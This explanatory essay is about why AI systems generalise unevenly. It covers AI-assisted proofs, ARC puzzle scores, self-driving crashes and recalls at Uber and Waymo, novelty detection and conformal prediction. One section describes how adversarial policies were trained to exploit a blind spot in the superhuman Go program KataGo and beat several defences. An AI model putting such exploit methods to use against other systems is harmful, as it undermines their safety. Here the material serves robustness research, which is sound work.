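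Proving the Riemann hypothesis may have required a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the problem partly because they are fairly sure that solving it takes one or the other. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. But Alpöge and Claude found a way around an obstacle that had kept Stepanov's method from working for whole numbers.

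Step-by-step checking makes a new proof much easier to trust. Generalisation bounds limit a model's average error on new cases from the training distribution, but checking a proof requires no assumption about where the problem came from, because the check is on the answer itself.

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem in each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

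1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A checker lets us pick out the correct proofs, typically about three mixed in with 297 wrong ones. Checking also makes long proofs possible. If 99.99 per cent of the lines in a 17-million-line proof were right, 1,700 would still be wrong, and any of them could ruin the proof. A checker can find these errors while the model can still correct them.

A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not independent, and extra attempts help less than this calculation implies. If the model has no chance of finding the right idea, checking will not help. The model still has to generalise, but because its attempts are checked, it can do so rarely and still produce a result that people can trust.

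### The puzzle of July 2026

In the same month that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, it scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's small puzzle games with the official harness. OpenAI pointed out that the model had succeeded at other games, beating Pokémon FireRed and a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended.

The model failed partly because the harness discarded its reasoning after every move. ARC Prize's analysis, which Alberto quotes, found that the model nearly always worked out the main rules of a game but could not combine what it had learned into longer plans. These explanations are compatible, because a model that loses its plan after each move will struggle to carry out a long one. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the same games by September, so the failure was not a lasting limit of such models.

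Proofs and puzzle games also differ in how success is measured, which a better memory would not change. One complete proof is enough, however many of the 64 agents fail. OpenAI could also choose which problems to attempt and which results to publish. In August it released ten more proofs, each costing less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI did not mention how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. The ARC score, by contrast, is an average over every game in the set, and wasted moves lower it.

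The tasks also differ in how much the model is told at the start. The prompt for the conjecture defined every term, stated exactly what would count as a solution and listed mistakes to look for. In the games, the player has to discover the goal, and each experiment uses up a move. A model could be very good at searching for an argument that meets a known standard but bad at finding out what the standard is. Williams raises the broader possibility that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding.

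Finally, "hard" and "easy" usually describe how difficult a task is for people. People remember what they were planning a moment ago without effort, so they hardly notice that a game requires it. People may have found the conjecture hard partly because they became discouraged, which does not happen to a program told to keep going. A person who can do the harder of two tasks can usually do the easier one, but there is no reason to expect the same order of difficulty in a system that learned differently and has different strengths.

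### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs

The board game Go provided an older example of this unevenness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues studied KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person. They trained a second program, the adversary, by rewarding it for wins against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

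Human amateurs could easily beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by steering the game into an unusual type of position that KataGo badly misjudged. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo had learned mostly from games against itself, in which such positions seldom arose, so its skill in normal play did not reveal the weakness.

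Defences helped against the known attack, but adversaries could still win most games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developers had added examples of the dangerous positions to its training, but a newly trained adversary still won 91 per cent of games. The researchers also trained KataGo repeatedly against new adversaries, after which another new adversary won 81 per cent. When they replaced the network with a transformer of the kind used for images, an adversary won 78 per cent.

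Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the original one. So KataGo had learned to handle particular examples without fully learning the general idea, much as some of Goldin's pupils could double one square but not the next. An average win rate is especially misleading here because an opponent can look for positions where the program is weak and return to them in every game.

### What people expect from a few answers

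Even experts can misjudge what a model will achieve. thezvi recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, 35 days before the proof, Tao had suggested the problem needed something beyond current AI and might be solved in 2050. A week before Alpöge released his proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035. Claude had estimated a 0.05 per cent chance of success within a 40-day period.

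Ordinary users face a similar problem when they have seen a model answer a few questions and must decide whether to trust it with another. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people how a model or a person had answered one question, and asked whether this changed their expectations about a different question. They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks.

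People's inferences were predictable, but models often did not perform as people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. Seeing a model answer hard questions correctly encourages people to use it more widely, including on questions it will get wrong, whereas people notice a weaker model's limits sooner.

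In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several generations of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and compared the results with people's ratings of difficulty. Models made more errors on questions that people considered harder, but the researchers found no range of easy questions in which users could count on a model to be right.

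The larger and more heavily trained models answered more questions correctly. They were also less likely to avoid questions they could not answer and more likely to give plausible wrong answers, which the people checking them often accepted. These models are several years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. But the July puzzle suggests that newer models can still achieve outstanding results while failing tasks people find easy.

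### A curve instead of an average

An agent-characteristic curve describes this unevenness more fully than an average score. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define it, following earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, as

ψ(h) = average success on tasks of difficulty h

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of two invented models solves on a test with equal numbers of tasks at five levels of difficulty.

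| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The averages are equal, but the models suit different purposes. A company that only has tasks from the first two levels should choose A, which always solves them, over B, which fails half the time. If a mathematician wants help with level-5 problems and can check each answer, only B is useful. Even if B solves a level-5 problem, we can't predict from that whether it will solve the next level-1 problem.

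Dhar and colleagues also measure how widely a model's successes are spread over the levels of difficulty. For a test with separate levels, their formula becomes

S² = (h₁ − m)²·ψ(h₁) + (h₂ − m)²·ψ(h₂) + …

where m is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves. They call 1/S the model's generality. For A, m is 1.8 and S² is 1.4, so its generality is about 0.85. For B, m is 3 and S² is 5, which gives about 0.45. A's higher value reflects a clean boundary between what it can and can't do.

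This number measures how concentrated a model's successes are, but not at which levels they occur. A third model that scored 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100 per cent at the five levels, the mirror image of A, would also have an average of 50 per cent and a generality of 0.85, although it would fail every task at the two easiest levels. Users therefore need to see the curve as well.

Any such curve also depends on how we measure difficulty. The cycle double cover conjecture is extremely hard if we rank tasks by how long people have failed at them, but much easier if we rank them by the length of the shortest solution. It seems that no single measure covering both a conjecture and a puzzle game would have predicted GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

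### Predicting success from a task's demands

In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed rating tasks on many scales instead of one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses 18, including scales for types of reasoning, knowledge of particular subjects, attention, and how unusual the task is. A rating of 0 means the task makes no demand of that kind, and 5 or more means the demand is very high. A language model assigned the ratings by following written definitions, which made it practical to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 existing tests.

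The researchers then compared the ratings with the results of 15 language models. For each scale, they plotted each model's success against the level of demand to get a characteristic curve. They defined the model's ability on that scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. This gives each model a profile rather than a single score, which can show that it is strong in mathematical reasoning but weak in something else that a task requires.

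They trained a simple program to estimate from the 18 ratings whether a given model would answer a question correctly. The program did better than ones that worked directly from the question's text, especially on task types and whole tests it had not been trained on. The ratings probably help because how similar two questions look does not always match how similar their demands are.

This approach could help a user recognise that a puzzle game requires abilities that a proof does not. But the experiments used short-answer questions that could be marked right or wrong, so they don't show how well the method works for long tasks in which a model acts, observes the result and acts again. The method can also miss weaknesses that depend on something the scales leave out. For example, rating ordinary Go positions would not have revealed that KataGo could lose to a player that amateurs beat. A profile,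 like an ARC score, applies only to the harness in which researchers tested the model.

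## Driving in unfamiliar traffic

A self-driving car has only one attempt at each situation, and nobody can check its choice before it acts. A mathematician, by contrast, can use a model that fails 297 times out of 300, because a checker picks out the correct proofs. Trust in the car has to rest on its record over many miles and on its ability to recognise situations it can't handle, and both are weakest when the situation is new.

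### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified the woman as the car approached:

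| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
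| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when it first detected her. Even within the software's limits on braking, it could have stopped in about three and a half seconds.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as moving with the traffic. But whenever the software changed the object's classification, it discarded those positions. It also assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. It therefore kept restarting its prediction and did not recognise that something was steadily crossing the road.

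The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because she was not near a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her movement only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

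Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, so the situation was unfamiliar only to the software. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. This shows that the changes dealt with the known case, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle other unfamiliar situations.

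The repeated changes of classification were a sign that the software did not recognise what was in front of the car. A more cautious design could have slowed the car until the classification settled.

### When the traffic lights went out

Waymo runs many of its driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go.

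During the San Francisco power outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service and had the cars pull over.

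The cars had encountered dark traffic lights before, and the same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time many more cars needed help at once. Suppose a company has 20 assistants who can each answer 60 requests an hour, or 1,200 in all. If 800 cars each send one request an hour, the assistants can keep up. If a power cut makes each car send two, 1,600 requests arrive and the queue grows by 400 every hour.

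Some of the stopped cars also blocked others. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, said that such gridlock may be hard to clear if remote assistants handle each car separately, because one car may have to move before another can. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

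### A wrong answer about a school bus

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. In late 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove past such buses, and Waymo issued a recall that updated the software in about 3,000 cars. In its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, but sometimes set off again before it had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm.

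Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo had updated its software by 17 November and considered its cars safer around school buses than human drivers. But violations continued, and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 by January.

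NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January in which a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

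In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents had happened after the update. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

### The recalls of 2026

Waymo issued several more recalls in 2026:

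| Recall | What the cars did | Waymo's first response |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Slowed down, then drove into standing water on faster roads | Stricter weather limits and updated maps |
| June | Entered closed freeway construction zones and kept driving at speed | Restricted freeway driving |
| November | Entered closed freeway lanes | Stopped freeway driving |
| November | Failed to keep obeying an officer who was directing traffic | Software update |

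The freeway problem came back after an attempted fix. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo paused freeway service in May and resumed it in July. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, Waymo's filing lists 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November.

On 11 November, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing two recent cases described in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In one, three cars entered an active construction zone. In the other, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too.

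The recall over police directions followed a crash in May. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. According to AutoSpies, the officer had signalled the car to stop before passing traffic blocked its view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Much as in Tempe, the software seems to have stopped using information it had a moment earlier. People know that an officer who is out of sight is still there, and Chollet counts this kind of knowledge among the assumptions people seem to be born with.

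Waymo's first response to floods and closed lanes was to limit where and when its cars could drive. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. Narrowing this domain reduces the number of situations in which the software has to generalise, but doesn't make it any better at generalising.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

These failures are compatible with a very good average. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes per million miles with those of people driving in the same areas:

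| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 |

The first row corresponds to about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 at the human rate. Waymo counts every such crash, whoever was at fault. It takes the human rates from police records and adjusts them to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The adjustment matters because human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

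Waymo also adjusts the last row for the estimated 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not adjust the serious-injury figures this way.

The company produces the comparison itself, but it uses peer-reviewed methods and publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Waymo's total crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year because it put more cars on the road.

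Another criticism is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars with fewer safety features, so beating it is a lower standard than matching a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover, so it can't calculate their crash rate. But an insurance study compared Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models over 25 million miles, and found that Waymo's had 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

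Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be this low unless its cars could handle many of the difficult situations that people face. This is persuasive for difficulties that occur regularly at this scale, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but less so for situations too rare to affect the average. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where the cars entered closed lanes. Crash totals also exclude errors that don't cause a crash, such as wrongly passing a school bus without hitting anyone.

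### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are so rare that even a very large number of miles provides limited evidence about them. Suppose a car has a constant rate of r deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently. The probability of no deaths in n miles is then e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we can set this probability to 5 per cent:

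e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. After 100 million miles without a death, for example, the bound is 3 deaths per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to a figure that researchers at the RAND Corporation used in 2016. To bring the bound down to that rate, a company needs

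3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million.

Waymo has driven close to 275 million miles, but this doesn't settle how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo includes deaths in its figures for serious crashes without counting them separately, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The national death rate also covers rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets.

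A quicker method is to simulate crashes in which people died. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Because these simulations are based on crashes that human drivers had, they can't show whether the software would make fatal mistakes that people wouldn't.

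### When future miles differ from past ones

The 3/n rule assumes that future miles carry the same risk as past ones. An overall death rate is an average over different situations, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose a car has 0.5 deaths per 100 million ordinary miles, but 500 per 100 million miles in closed freeway lanes. If closed lanes make up one mile in 10,000, the overall rate is

0.9999 × 0.5 + 0.0001 × 500 ≈ 0.55

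If the company expands to roads where closed lanes make up one mile in 100, the rate becomes

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 500 ≈ 5.5

The risk is ten times as high, although the car hasn't changed. We couldn't have predicted this from the earlier record, because closed lanes contributed so little to it. A guarantee for new roads would need some measure of how much they differ from the old ones, as with the bound for photographs from a new source.

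The software changes too. Waymo combines the miles driven by many versions because each version alone has too few. That is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect on safety, but a new version starts with no miles of its own. Before a release, the company therefore relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

The 3/n rule also assumes independent events. The cars in a fleet share the same software, so one unfamiliar situation can cause many of them to fail on the same day, as the power cut did. Adding more cars in the same conditions would not have revealed this problem before the first large power cut.

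### Noticing the unfamiliar

If a company can't test every situation in advance, its cars need a way to detect situations they can't handle. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review methods for this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, and point out that an input can be inside the operational design domain and still be unlike the model's training data.

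One example is a traffic sign recognition system developed for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it, either because it appeared in too few training images or because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The woman killed by an Uber test car in Tempe was also inside the domain, since she was on a route that Uber had mapped for testing and Uber allowed testing at night.

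Sensor faults can also make inputs unfamiliar, such as when a camera starts producing blurred images. Hodge and colleagues find that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs can support safety arguments throughout a system's development, not just on the road. Developers also need to plan what happens immediately after an alarm and how engineers will later look for the cause.

A detector usually calculates a novelty score for each input and raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. One simple score is the distance between the input and the most similar training example, measured using the activations in one of the network's inner layers.

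A detector of unfamiliar inputs can raise a false alarm on a familiar input or miss an unfamiliar one. Raising its threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Suppose one in 10,000 scenes is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 per cent of these but raises an alarm on 1 per cent of familiar scenes. In a million scenes, it will catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, even though the detector seems accurate. Uber's one-second delay was also a response to false alarms.

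An alarm helps only if the car has a safe fallback. Stopping is usually safe in a car park, but it can be dangerous on a freeway, and in San Francisco it blocked the streets. Asking a person for help works only if that person is attentive, correct and available. Uber's operator was not watching the road, Waymo's assistant gave the wrong answer about the bus, and during the power cut the assistants could not keep up with the requests. Engineers therefore have to test the car and its human helpers as one system, including on days when many cars need help at once.

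### A guarantee that needs familiar data

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, turns a model's uncertain answers into sets of answers with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose a network gives probabilities for whether an object is a pedestrian, bicycle, vehicle or something else. Engineers take 999 labelled examples that they did not use for training and give each a score:

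score = 1 − probability the network gave to the right answer

They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 950th. If that score is 0.9, the system keeps every answer that the network gives a probability of at least 0.1 for each new object. If the network gives 0.45 to bicycle, 0.35 to pedestrian, 0.15 to vehicle and 0.05 to something else, the system keeps the first three, and the car can plan for all of them. In Tempe, the software used only one classification at a time.

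The set contains the right answer at least 95 per cent of the time if the new example is exchangeable with the 999 others, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 examples is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 950. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the sets are then larger and less useful.

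The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the system could miss the right answer every time in a situation that makes up 1 per cent of cases and still be right 95 per cent of the time overall. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which fails if the new example comes from a different distribution. It therefore stops applying in the unfamiliar situations where it would be most useful.

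The same method can set the threshold for a novelty detector. If the detector raises an alarm only when a new input's novelty score ranks among the ten highest of the 1,000, at most 1 per cent of familiar inputs will cause a false alarm. This works for any novelty score, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses, because that depends on what those inputs are like, and the engineers have no examples of them.

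### Detectors must generalise too

Every new street scene differs from all earlier ones in some way, so a detector that raised an alarm at any difference would raise one constantly. A useful detector has to separate harmless differences, such as an unfamiliar shop sign, from those that require a different response. One based on overall appearance may detect thick fog but miss a closed freeway lane, which can look like an ordinary lane with a few cones. As with "jump twice", the parts of the scene may all be familiar even though the combination is new.

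Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a system trained on daytime images has to work at night. The right answer can also change while the input stays the same. Drivers may turn right at a red light in most of the United States, but usually not in New York City. Two junctions can therefore look identical but require different behaviour, and a detector that received only the images could not distinguish them. The system also needs the car's location and the local rule, which somebody must have supplied.

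A detector can also miss goal misgeneralisation, since an agent may have learned the wrong goal from scenes that look perfectly familiar.

Engineers can improve a detector with examples of floods, closed lanes and dark traffic lights, but those situations are then no longer new to it. A fairer test is to leave out one kind of situation, such as floods, during development and then check whether the detector flags it. Success would be encouraging, but it would be evidence about other unfamiliar hazards only if a detector that recognises one tends to recognise others. That is again a question about generalisation, and engineers can test it only with hazards they have already thought of.
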